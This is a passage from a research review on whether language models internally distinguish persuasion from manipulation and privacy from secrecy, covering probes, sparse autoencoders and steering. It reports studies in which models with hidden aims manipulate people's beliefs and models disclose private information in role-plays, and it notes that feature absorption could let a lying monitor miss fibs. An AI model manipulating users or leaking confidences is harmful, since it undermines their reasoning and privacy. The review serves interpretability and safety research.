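Diera and Scherp conclude that synonymy is the hardest relation to read and antonymy the easiest. The antonymy result is well supported, though antonyms may be easier partly because many share a stem, like *lawful* and *unlawful*. The evidence that synonymy is hardest is weaker. At Llama's best layer, synonymy scores only 0.01 below the "more general" relation, with a margin of error of 0.03 on each figure, and it scores higher when averaged over layers. The results also depend on wording. When the pairs appeared in a new sentence, "A occurs with B", Llama's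 accuracy averaged over relations and layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the best layer did no worse.

Recognising that two words are synonyms is a different task from telling them apart. A model could represent *lie* and *fib* as distinct and still contain no readable sign that they are close in meaning. In a second measurement, which bears more directly on separation, Diera and Scherp compared the words in the synonym and antonym pairs by cosine similarity, without any surrounding sentence. After the first layer, synonym and antonym pairs had nearly the same cosines, though a slight difference returned at Llama's last layer. Yet a probe could detect antonymy in Llama almost perfectly. So cosines between raw activations can miss even the difference between a synonym and an opposite.

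The study also used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each. For each relation, Diera and Scherp picked the features with the largest weights in a probe, 256 of them in Llama. Adding the synonym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classed as synonyms by 66 percentage points, and the rise for antonyms was 79 points. When they set the features to zero, the probe no longer gave the correct answer for 24 per cent of synonym pairs and 62 per cent of antonym pairs. Random features had less than a tenth of these effects. The small effect of ablation on synonymy suggests that Llama spreads the information over many features, so that removing 256 leaves much of it in place. In the two smaller models, adding or removing features did little. The results don't establish that Llama uses these features when it generates text, because the experiments measured only the probe's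 output and the features were chosen for their weight in a probe.

### Meaning by layer

Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, examined which layers of a language model order sentences by meaning. The test sentences expressed 40 properties, such as *hot*, in five languages. The properties were in groups of four, so *hot* had neighbours such as *warm* and *cold*. The models came from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters. A layer passed if, both within and across languages, sentences about the same property were closer together on average than sentences about neighbouring properties, which were closer than sentences about unrelated ones.

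With raw cosines, only two layers passed, both in Gemma, because the sentences grouped mainly by language. Godoy Ortiz then removed the five directions along which activations varied most (eight in Pythia). After that, 19 per cent of layers passed in Gemma, 21 per cent in Pythia, 59 per cent in Llama and 76 per cent in Qwen. The choice of layer also mattered when Godoy Ortiz matched a sentence in one language to the nearest of 40 candidates in another. The nearest candidate expressed the same property 33 per cent of the time halfway through Gemma and 70 per cent of the time about a third of the way through, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. An experimenter who looked for persuasion and manipulation at a single layer, without removing the dominant directions, could easily conclude that a model merges them when it doesn't.

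This is still coarser than distinguishing near-synonyms. The neighbours of *hot* include its opposite, and the averages don't show how well the models separate *hot* from *warm*.

Results are less encouraging with Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions along which all the sentences vary a lot. Translations of the same sentence were still the closest pairs. But free rewordings of one property, such as "The object is hot" and "You would burn yourself on it", were farther apart on average than sentences about different properties. This held in at least 84 per cent of layers when Godoy Ortiz averaged activations over the sentence. Variation within a concept can therefore exceed the distance between concepts. This may be a greater problem for persuasion and manipulation, because people can do either in far more ways than an object can be hot.

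Godoy Ortiz's second experiment lengthened phrases step by step. Some chains narrowed the meaning, as in *report*, *audit report*, *environmental audit report*. Others added only typical details, as in *written dated report*. Narrowing moved the activations farther from the starting point, and different sentences built around the narrowed phrase clustered more tightly. A further control stacked near-synonyms, ending in *large big huge enormous object*. If the models treated these words as interchangeable, stacking them should tighten the cluster less than narrowing does. This happened in two of the four models. The control used just four chains, so this is weak evidence, and the experiment didn't compare *big* with *large* directly.

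### What concept vectors leave out

Some near-synonyms cover a narrower category than others. Under the definitions Edmonds and Hirst use, for example, lies include fibs as one type. Gangloff tested whether concept vectors capture this kind of inclusion between mathematical structures. If they do, texts about a structure should score higher on the vectors of structures that include it than on those of unrelated structures equally far away in the network of definitions. In four models, this happened in 49 to 55 per cent of comparisons, about what chance would produce. The scores also did not show which of two structures included the other.

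The models had the information that the concept vectors lacked. Gangloff's probe for instances of a structure could tell true statements from near misses such as "S₃ is an abelian group". (S₃, the group of symmetries of a triangle, is a group but not an abelian one, because the order of operations matters.) After training only on statements about other structures, the probe did this with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. When Gangloff used concept vectors to score which objects belonged to a structure, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.67.

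Gangloff fixed much of this by changing how the vector was made. The new version averaged activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and subtracted the average for objects that did not belong. It reached 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions, but on ordinary texts about six closely matched pairs of objects, no version got more than two pairs right. The improvement still shows that if concept vectors for persuasion and manipulation fail to separate the two concepts, the fault may lie in the vectors. An experimenter could try reading activations at the point where the text describes the act, with the neighbouring concept as the contrast.

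### One feature or two

With probes and concept vectors, a researcher has to choose the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so in principle it could reveal whether a model has one concept or two. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

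f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any one text, and λ sets the balance between the two. The number of features is fixed before training. By default, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,576 features, or 32 for each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation, with λ = 0.05.

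This loss has no term for meaning. The table shows what the loss rewards in the toy model, where the averages are (4, 1) for persuasion and (4, −1) for manipulation. It compares three sets of features at λ = 0.05, for texts that lie exactly on the averages.

| Features | Number needed | Squared error | Total activation | Loss per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature, "influence" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.20 |
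| One for persuasion, one for manipulation | 2 | 0 | 4.12 | 0.21 |
| "Influence", plus "honest" and "dishonest" | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |

If there is room, two features are better than one. When the number of features is limited, a second feature for these concepts has to reduce the total loss by more than it would elsewhere. Here it reduces the loss by about 1 per text, the square of half the distance between the averages, and only on texts about persuasion or manipulation. If the two concepts were rarer or closer together, the reduction would be smaller, and a small sparse autoencoder would be more likely to give them a single feature. A feature labelled with both persuasion and manipulation may therefore reflect the size of the autoencoder more than the model's concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states the general limit that every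 concept can have its own feature only if there are at least as many features as concepts.

The third row is arranged like Edmonds and Hirst's lexicon, with a shared core and small differences. It reconstructs the texts perfectly, but more has to be active at once, so its loss is higher than that of two features that each contain the whole shared part and have a cosine of 0.88. Setting the manipulation feature to zero would not affect persuasion texts, because the feature is inactive on them, but removing its direction from the activations would damage the representations of those texts, as in the earlier ablation example.

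A larger sparse autoencoder does not necessarily divide concepts more finely. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared standard sparse autoencoders of different sizes on images and found that the larger ones kept almost the same broad feature for golden retrievers, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 across sizes. The paper's alternative method, ConSDL, learned several features for different visual details of the dogs at larger sizes. A feature for plants in the language model Pythia-160M followed a similar pattern.

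### Splitting and absorption

Researchers described feature splitting in 2023 and feature absorption in 2024. In splitting, a larger sparse autoencoder has several narrow features where a smaller one has one broad feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the lost general category may be the one the model uses. Finding separate features for persuasion and manipulation would therefore not prove that the model treats them as two concepts.

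In absorption, a general feature stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. In *Tree SAE*'s example, one feature is active on female names and another specialises in "Lily". Training tends to stop the general feature from activating on "Lily", so that it comes to mean "female name except Lily". The sparsity penalty is again the cause. Suppose "female name" and "Lily" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "Lily" is their sum. Two accurate features would each be active at 1, for a total of 2. If the "Lily" feature instead points along the sum, it can reconstruct the sum by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general result that absorption lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. It reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise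 with the number of features and the sparsity.

A feature for lying could likewise fail to activate on fibs, and a monitor that watched only that feature would miss them. Enlarging the autoencoder to separate near-synonyms may make such gaps more common. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty to reduce both splitting and absorption by discouraging several features from representing the same thing. But near-synonyms have so much in common that the penalty might merge them.

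Whether two features count as the same can depend on how they are compared. One measure compares their directions. Another compares their activity, giving 1 if they are always active in proportion and 0 if they are never active together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that these measures can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction and never be active together, as when a feature splits into two, each active on a different share of its texts. Perpendicular features can also always be active together.

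Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how removing each feature's contribution changes the model's output. If the rest of the model is linear, this equals the activity measure multiplied by the cosine between the two features' effects on the output. Two features that are never active together then have a causal similarity of zero, whatever their directions. However, steering adds a feature's direction whether or not the feature is active. If a persuasion feature and a manipulation feature were never active together but had the same direction, steering with either would be identical, even though their causal similarity would be zero.

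The division into features can also change between training runs, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports. Experimenters who find either one or two features for a pair of concepts should therefore check whether the result recurs in other runs.

### Word senses and close concepts

Minegishi and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word with several senses. Half the pairs use the word in the same sense and half in different senses, such as *space* in "The astronauts walked in outer space" and "The space between his teeth". They counted an autoencoder as correct on a pair if its most active feature at the shared word was the same for the same sense, or different for different senses. In GPT-2, accuracy rose with the number of features up to about 49,000, then levelled off. Different senses more often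 had different most active features from about the sixth of the twelve layers onward.

Two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, did worse on this test than plain ReLU. Engineers introduced both to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, so a better score on the training objective doesn't guarantee better separation of meanings. Giving different senses different top features doesn't show that an autoencoder separates meanings either. An autoencoder with random activity scored best on that measure, because it gave almost everything different features.

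Word senses also ought to be much easier to separate than near-synonyms. The two senses of *space* have the same spelling but little shared meaning, whereas *persuade* and *manipulate* overlap in much of their meaning.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied closely related concepts. They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their sets of active features, then grouped words such as *hawk* and *penguin* into categories. In Gemma 3 270M, the feature sets matched human categories no better than the model's ordinary activations did. For most categories, the overlap was also essentially unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each member is, such as the judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

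They then added adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on *shovel* should stay active and others should become active too. Across 200 series of phrases, the changes in the active features did not match people's judgments of how much the concept had changed. Listing the features that differ between a persuasive text and a manipulative one would therefore be a poor test of separation, since an irrelevant adjective can also change the list.

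### What a feature's label establishes

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and often check the label by steering with the feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that this can give an incomplete account of what the feature causes.

Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it that was most active when the model disclaimed human feelings or compared itself with humans. Without steering, 97 per cent of answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature's direction at a moderate strength reduced this to 61 per cent, which fits the label. But it also raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 6 to 100 per cent, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text had not broken down, since 89 per cent of the answers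 passed a check for low repetition and varied vocabulary.

A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers passed the same check. A standard detector of broken text had flagged none of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other clean case, but they attribute this to the poor quality of the model's steered text. A label can therefore be misleading, but they give no estimate of how common such features are.

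Their second finding, on causal separation, is that nearly perpendicular directions affected the same behaviour, as in model B. Three Qwen features with labels related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder had pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. At the strength they used, suppressing any one of these features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three replaced the content of the instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that disturbed the activations about as much did this in 6 of 2,400 outputs, and five other sets of three features never did. In Llama, part of the joint effect disappeared once the experimenters matched the size of the disturbance, so this result is less general than the first.

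None of these features concerned near-synonyms. But even if a feature is most active on manipulative text, steering with it could change the tone, the topic or persuasion in general, and only testing the output can rule that out.

### Cleaning up concept vectors

Sparse autoencoders may be useful even if their features are imperfect. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the features only to filter ordinary concept vectors. They score each feature by the difference in its average activation between texts with and without the concept, relative to how much its activation varies. To make the concept stand out from whatever else varies in the texts, they multiply the activations of the highest-scoring features by 10 to 100, rebuild the model's activations and compute the concept vector from the result.

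The experiments covered six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts each. For sycophancy, steering with a difference-in-means vector moved 18 per cent of outputs in the intended direction before the vector was filtered and 24 per cent after. For political speech, the figure rose from 20 to 36 per cent. The abstract reports gains of 4 to 16 per cent, but for corrigibility the difference-in-means vector gained only 2 points, or one prompt in 50. Several other gains amount to two or three prompts. Still, the filtered vector did better in all twelve comparisons. In a check on three concepts, amplifying the features the method had not selected usually made steering worse, which suggests that the method selects relevant features.

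Zhao and colleagues measured whether steering produced the intended concept and stayed on topic, but did not test its effect on a neighbouring concept. The toy model suggests that amplifying features could either leave two concepts as similar as before or make them more similar. If the autoencoder has separate features for persuasion and manipulation, amplifying each concept's own feature lengthens its vector without changing its direction, so the cosine between the two stays at 0.88. The filter keeps what they share because it is part of each concept, not noise. If the autoencoder has only a shared "influence" feature, amplifying it tenfold changes the vectors to (40, 1) and (40, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.999.

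## What is known about persuasion and manipulation, and about privacy and secrecy?

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model represents persuasion separately from manipulation, or privacy separately from secrecy. Researchers have instead trained probes on persuasive conversations and on breaches of privacy, and measured how well models detect manipulation and keep secrets.

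### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on activations from a late layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as it processed conversations in which one party tries to persuade the other. One probe predicted whether the attempt succeeded. Another predicted whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Five more each predicted whether the listener was high or low in one of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

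GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class. The tests used two other datasets. In DailyPersuasion, both speakers are language models. In PersuasionForGood, people try to persuade each other to give to charity, and the data show whether they gave. Most attempts in both datasets succeed, so GPT-4.1 generated more failed ones.

The success probe worked best where the listener made a decision. On DailyPersuasion, its AUROC was low for most of the conversation and reached 1 at the second-last turn, because listeners usually stay sceptical until the end. On PersuasionForGood, it peaked between turns 8 and 12 of about 20, where people tend to say whether they will donate. Prompting Llama to judge success gave peaks at nearly the same turns, so the probe's main advantage is speed, since it needs very little computation once the activations exist. In one failed persuasion attempt,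 the probe's estimate fell when the listener refused but rose again at "Have a nice day!", so it was partly detecting friendliness.

The strategy probe is harder to assess because there were no reliable labels. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on strategies with a kappa of only 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's output over all conversations at each turn and compared the result with the average from GPT-4.1 Nano. At most turns, the probe came closer to that average than prompting Llama did. But two methods can agree on average and still disagree about individual conversations, and GPT-4.1 Nano isn't a dependable standard, since it apparently counted greetings as emotional appeals. For personality, neither method was consistently better, as probes did best on extraversion and prompting on conscientiousness.

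Even a perfect strategy probe would not show whether an attempt to persuade was legitimate. At both dinners, Ruth appeals to credibility by mentioning the optician and to emotion by mentioning her sleepless nights, so the probe would classify both transcripts the same way. If her father sells the car each time, the success probe would not distinguish them either.

The success probe is also limited as evidence about the concept of persuasion, because both of its classes, successful and failed persuasion, contain an attempt to persuade. Whatever Llama uses to represent such attempts is common to both classes and largely cancels out. The probe's direction is probably closer to "the listener agrees" than to "someone is persuading", so comparing it with a manipulation vector would reveal little. Jaipersaud and colleagues leave manipulation to future work.

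### Feature 7799

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features, lists one feature that seems to merge persuasion and manipulation. It is feature 7799 of an autoencoder for layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, from the Llama Scope collection. GPT-4o mini labelled it "themes related to manipulation and persuasion in social contexts". The words that the feature's direction promotes most strongly include *lure*, *allure*, *tempt*, *promise*, *offer* and *attractive*.

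The feature labelled with both persuasion and manipulation could be active on some texts about each concept, or on texts about something else that often accompanies both, so we can't conclude from the label that Llama has a single concept for the two. The words the feature promotes suggest enticement, which can be honest or dishonest. For example, a shop that advertises a good offer can entice people without manipulating them.

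Machine-written labels can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as related to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, and a narrower description about the programming language Dart worked much better. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), labels that held in well-represented languages often failed in Serbian, with up to four times as many misses as within a single language, and it was impossible to tell from the labels where they would fail.

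Other features of the same model could carry the distinction that feature 7799 appears to lack. The table lists some candidates for both pairs. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features except the one at layer 17, which comes from a larger series.

| Feature | Layer | Machine-written label | Share of tokens on which it is active | Some of the words it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7799 | 16 | themes related to manipulation and persuasion in social contexts | 0.179% | lure, tempt, promise |
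| 8357 | 16 | mentions of social control and manipulation themes | 2.303% | Furthermore, industry |
| 106873 | 17 | instances of persuasion and attempts to convince someone | 0.044% | yesterday, tonight |
| 15506 | 2 | terms related to deceptive or manipulative behavior | 0.015% | no clear pattern |
| 3506 | 3 | phrases indicating persuasion or attempts to convince others | 0.019% | no clear pattern |
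| 5789 | 19 | phrases related to secrecy and privacy | 0.042% | secret, selfish |
| 12562 | 18 | terms related to privacy and data protection | 0.047% | privacy, GDPR |

Feature 8357 comes from the same autoencoder as 7799, and its label mentions manipulation but not persuasion. But according to Neuronpedia, it is active on about one token in 43. Social control is not that common in web text, so the label must be too narrow. Neuronpedia also has a feature labelled with persuasion alone, but it is at another layer and in a larger autoencoder. The early-layer features for manipulative behaviour and attempts to convince also come from two different autoencoders. None of these pairings shows how a single layer divides the two concepts.

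Testing this would require matched texts, such as the transcripts of Ruth's dinners together with their backgrounds. An experimenter would run both versions through the model and record every layer 16 feature whose activity differs, whatever its label. If feature 7799 were equally active on both versions, it could still be a general "influence" feature, with another feature marking the dishonesty. If it were active on only one version, the joint label would be wrong. Even two features with separate labels could result from feature splitting. *DECODE* (2026) calls it "incoherent splitting" when two such features divide one concept without a clear boundary.

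The evidence on privacy and secrecy is similarly unclear. Neuronpedia lists a feature at layer 19 of Llama whose label covers both, and one at layer 18 for privacy and data protection. The layer 18 feature promotes *GDPR* and *EU* along with *privacy*, so it may represent a legal topic rather than the idea that some matters are nobody else's business. In the smaller model Gemma 2B, a Neuronpedia feature promotes *privacy*, *confidentiality* and *secrecy* together. Near-synonyms would be expected to share a feature like this whether or not other features distinguish them.

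### Do models label manipulation as people do?

Behavioural tests can show whether a model's judgments confuse two concepts, but not how the model represents them. The main obstacle to testing persuasion and manipulation is that researchers define them in incompatible ways. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) also uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) contrasts manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) instead treats persuasion as a kind of manipulation, listing "Persuasion or Seduction" among its manipulation techniques. Under that list, a model could be marked wrong for not labelling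 honest persuasion as manipulative.

Models did poorly on that class. Across four prompting methods, they found only 1 to 4 per cent of its instances in one set of results and 15 to 47 per cent in another. It isn't clear how much of this poor performance is due to the models and how much is due to the odd category.

When asked only whether a dialogue is manipulative, models seem to make the opposite error of flagging dialogues that are not. *MentalManip* (2024) provides film dialogues with human labels, including 899 non-manipulative ones used to check whether models flag too many. Models did better on the version of the dataset where all annotators agreed on the labels than on the version labelled by majority vote. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) reports that, on the easier version and without examples in the prompt,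 GPT-4o found 95.2 per cent of the manipulative dialogues. But only 74.1 per cent of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative, and its overall accuracy was 73.9 per cent.

Those three figures determine how often it raised false alarms. Let p be the share of dialogues that are manipulative and f the share of harmless dialogues that GPT-4o flagged. Then

0.952p / (0.952p + (1 − p)f) = 0.741

0.952p + (1 − p)(1 − f) = 0.739

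which gives p ≈ 0.69 and f ≈ 0.73. GPT-4o called nearly three quarters of the harmless dialogues manipulative, and a program that flagged everything would have scored about 69 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so its successors may do much better. The harmless dialogues were also not chosen as honest attempts to persuade, which means the test can't tell whether persuasion in particular sets off false alarms.

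Measuring whether people change their minds cannot replace labels, because it does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in which 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read static information cards. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because either kind of influence can produce the change. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

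Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar mismatch when 1,035 people sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. They applied the prompts from four earlier detection methods, including those of Jaipersaud and colleagues, and the tactics detected did not track how far people's beliefs moved. They also treat whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions, and they gave the model harmful hidden aims in some conversations and prosocial ones in others. This makes it possible to distinguish a detector of manipulation from a detector of wrongdoing.

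### Appropriate flows of information

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, provide evidence about privacy from inside models, but they do not contrast it with secrecy. Starting from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, they tested whether four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent the difference between appropriate and inappropriate flows of information. Each of their 500 matched pairs of texts kept the person and the information the same. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. They followed each text with a prompt to judge the practice and applied a logistic probe to the activation at the prompt's last token.

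At its best layer, the probe separated the two classes perfectly in every model, but it could have done so using words like *specialist* and *party*. A probe trained on these pairs also reached an AUROC of 0.84 on ConfAIde, a separate benchmark, which is more convincing.

Wang and colleagues conclude from a second method that privacy is not a single direction. They took the differences within pairs, subtracted the average difference and looked for the direction in which the remainder varied most. This direction scored only 0.43 on ConfAIde, while three directions found in the same way scored 0.77. The low score seems to reflect the method more than the models, because subtracting the average difference removes exactly what a difference-in-means vector would keep, and the logistic probe that scored 0.84 is itself a single direction.

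They also report that the type of information, the recipient and the terms of the exchange occupy independent parts of activation space. They fitted a subspace to the five values of each parameter, such as *employer* and *journalist* for the recipient. Classifiers identified each parameter's values almost perfectly in its own subspace, but only at about the chance rate of 20 per cent in the others. Judging an information flow requires identifying the recipient, but a model could distinguish an employer from a journalist without representing which of them may be told.

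The models' behaviour was much worse than the probe scores. In 200 role-plays, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information 42.5 per cent of the time, and the four models leaked in 24 to 39 per cent of ConfAIde's scenarios. Adding one direction for each parameter cut Llama's rate in the role-plays to 0.5 per cent. (The paper also gives 5.0 per cent, but the stated reduction of 98.8 per cent fits the lower figure.) But the same steering reduced Llama's helpfulness on 200 unrelated instructions from 4.58 to 1.00, and its coherence to 1.00, on a scale from 1 to 5. At half the strength, leakage on ConfAIde was 2.6 per cent, but helpfulness was still only 1.04. A model this impaired would disclose little anyway, so these experiments don't establish that the directions control a concept of privacy.

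They also don't show whether models keep privacy and secrecy separate, because the scenarios don't distinguish the two. In a typical role-play, Alex confides an eating disorder and asks for it to stay private, and Wang and colleagues say they built such cases from "secret-keeping" templates. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) similarly discusses contextual integrity under the heading "Secrets are contextual". Writers on privacy in language models often use "secret" to mean private information, without implying guilt.

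### Keeping a secret

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) studied secrecy as a task. A model was given one of 15 secret words, such as *violin*, *patience* or *invoice*, and asked to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. A second copy of the model then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

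The secret word never appeared in a story, but it often shaped the plot. With *lighthouse* as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The guesser chose the right story 79 per cent of the time for Llama 4, 78 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 42 per cent for GPT-5.4. A score reliably below 50 per cent also means that information about the secret leaked, since an eavesdropper could reverse the guesses.

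When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid any associated theme or image, most overcompensated. Asked to hide *patience*, Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at ninety. Accuracy fell to 25 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. Among the five main models, only DeepSeek V3.2 was near 50 per cent. However, with this instruction, guessers named the word outright in only 2 of 210 trials, instead of 45.

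Telling the model to focus on a decoy word moved some of the leakage to the decoy. For Llama 4, guessers then did no better than chance on the real secret but were right about the decoy 71 per cent of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't leak detectably, while the 70-billion version leaked at 84 per cent. Larger models may be better at carrying the prompt's content through a long text.

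These results concern models' behaviour, not their internal representations. A model could distinguish secrecy from privacy perfectly and still be unable to keep *lighthouse* out of a story. The secrets are also arbitrary words that aren't private to anyone. The experiment would be more relevant with a small change, replacing "secret word" with "private word" in the instruction and comparing both the leakage and the activations. Judging the text alone might still miss some leakage, because *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can refuse to state a secret while other properties of its output reveal it.

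### A direct test of persuasion and manipulation

A direct test needs stories in which the moral difference is not tied to particular words. Suppose an optician is worried about Ruth's father's eyes in some stories and satisfied with them in others. Ruth always knows what the optician said. She reports either that the optician is worried, because she wants her father to stop driving, or that the optician is satisfied, because she relies on her father for lifts.

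| What the optician found | What Ruth reports | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Cause for worry | Worry | Persuasion |
| Cause for worry | Satisfaction | Manipulation |
| No problem | Worry | Manipulation |
| No problem | Satisfaction | Persuasion |

Each finding and each report occurs equally often under both concepts, so no single word predicts the label. A probe can succeed only if the model has compared what Ruth knows with what she says.

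Vocabulary can then vary independently. In half the stories, father and daughter have just watched a programme about a swindler who *tricks* and *exploits* widows, and in the other half, one about a barrister who *argues* and *convinces*. Each story then has eight versions, so 60 topics, from driving to inheritance, give 480 stories. Each should also exist in several paraphrases.

In these stories manipulation always involves a lie, so a probe might be detecting lies or wrongdoing in general. Three further sets of stories could test for this. In one, Ruth lies about what her curtains cost, with no wish to influence anyone's decision. In another, she sells the car without asking, which is wrong but doesn't involve influencing her father's thinking. In the last, she truthfully threatens to stop bringing the grandchildren, which is pressure without deceit. A probe for manipulation should give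 low scores to the first two sets. Scores for the third should be reported separately, because it is disputed whether such threats count as manipulation.

People should rate each story on two separate scales, one for how manipulative it is and one for how wrong it is. If each participant rated 20 stories on different topics, 240 people would provide ten ratings per story. Some stories should give Ruth a good reason for lying, as Shen and colleagues did by using prosocial aims, so that the two ratings can differ. Because annotators agreed poorly on rhetorical strategies, the main test should use only stories on which nearly all raters agree.

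All versions should end with the same neutral sentence, such as "They finished dinner at nine", and the probe should read the activation there. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 14 models, the features it located depended on the last word of the prompt, especially when that was a moral word such as "morally". Ending with a request to judge the story could therefore create the distinction that the experimenter hopes to find.

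The experimenter would train one probe on 40 topics and test it on the other 20, using paraphrases it had not seen. They would train a second probe only on stories where the vocabulary matches the conduct, as it does in most real datasets, so that swindlers manipulate and barristers persuade. If the first probe succeeds and the second fails on mismatched stories, the model has the distinction, but a probe trained on typical data would learn the vocabulary instead.

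For geometric separation, the experimenter would compute each concept's difference-in-means vector twice, from separate halves of the topics, with stories that involve no attempt at influence as the contrast. Call the manipulation vectors m and m′ and the persuasion vectors p and p′. Sampling noise lowers every cosine, but if the noise in the two halves is independent, one can correct for it approximately:

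corrected cosine = cos(m, p′) / √(cos(m, m′) × cos(p, p′))

If the cosine similarity is 0.9 between the two manipulation vectors, 0.8 between the two persuasion vectors, and 0.72 between the manipulation and persuasion vectors, the corrected value is 0.72/√(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. The two concepts would then overlap substantially without being identical. A corrected value near 1 would mean that noise alone could account for the difference between the manipulation and persuasion vectors.

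The last step is steering. The model would write Ruth's side of new conversations with and without each vector, and raters who did not know how each reply was produced would score separately how far it manipulates and how far it offers true and relevant reasons. The conversations should cover several different situations, because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found no stable tendency to manipulate across tasks. Parts of this have been done before. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) includes manipulation among its 50 behaviours, and in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), annotators picked the most and least manipulative of three replies, one of which was steered. The comparison should include text steered with random vectors of equal strength as well as unsteered text, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions can themselves reduce a text's lexical diversity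 by about a third.

The experimenter should fix the criteria in advance. The cut-offs below are only reasonable conventions, and results between them would count as partial overlap.

| Measurement | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new topics and paraphrases | At least 80% correct with either vocabulary | No better than with shuffled labels |
| Corrected cosine | Below 0.8 | Indistinguishable from 1 |
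| Steering with either vector | The other concept's score moves less than a quarter as much | The other score moves at least three quarters as much, in the same direction |

A failed probe would count as evidence that the model merges two concepts only if a similar probe succeeded on an equally difficult comparison. That comparison could use a story in which Ruth reports the colour of a neighbour's new car, rightly or wrongly, with nothing at stake. If no probe could distinguish her correct reports from her incorrect ones, the model might simply have failed to represent the facts of the story.

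### Adapting the test to privacy and secrecy

The same method works for privacy and secrecy if we vary who has a stake in the information. Suppose Ruth's father puts a letter in a drawer and tells nobody. It may be from the optician, about his failing sight, or from the bank, about a loan he can't repay. The optician's letter affects Ruth because he drives her children to school. The bank's letter affects a neighbour who guaranteed the loan. Keeping the optician's letter from the neighbour, or the bank's letter from Ruth, is ordinary privacy. Keeping either letter from the person it affects is the kind of secret that Warren and Laslett think others would condemn. Again, we can't tell which concept applies from the letter alone or from the person left out alone.

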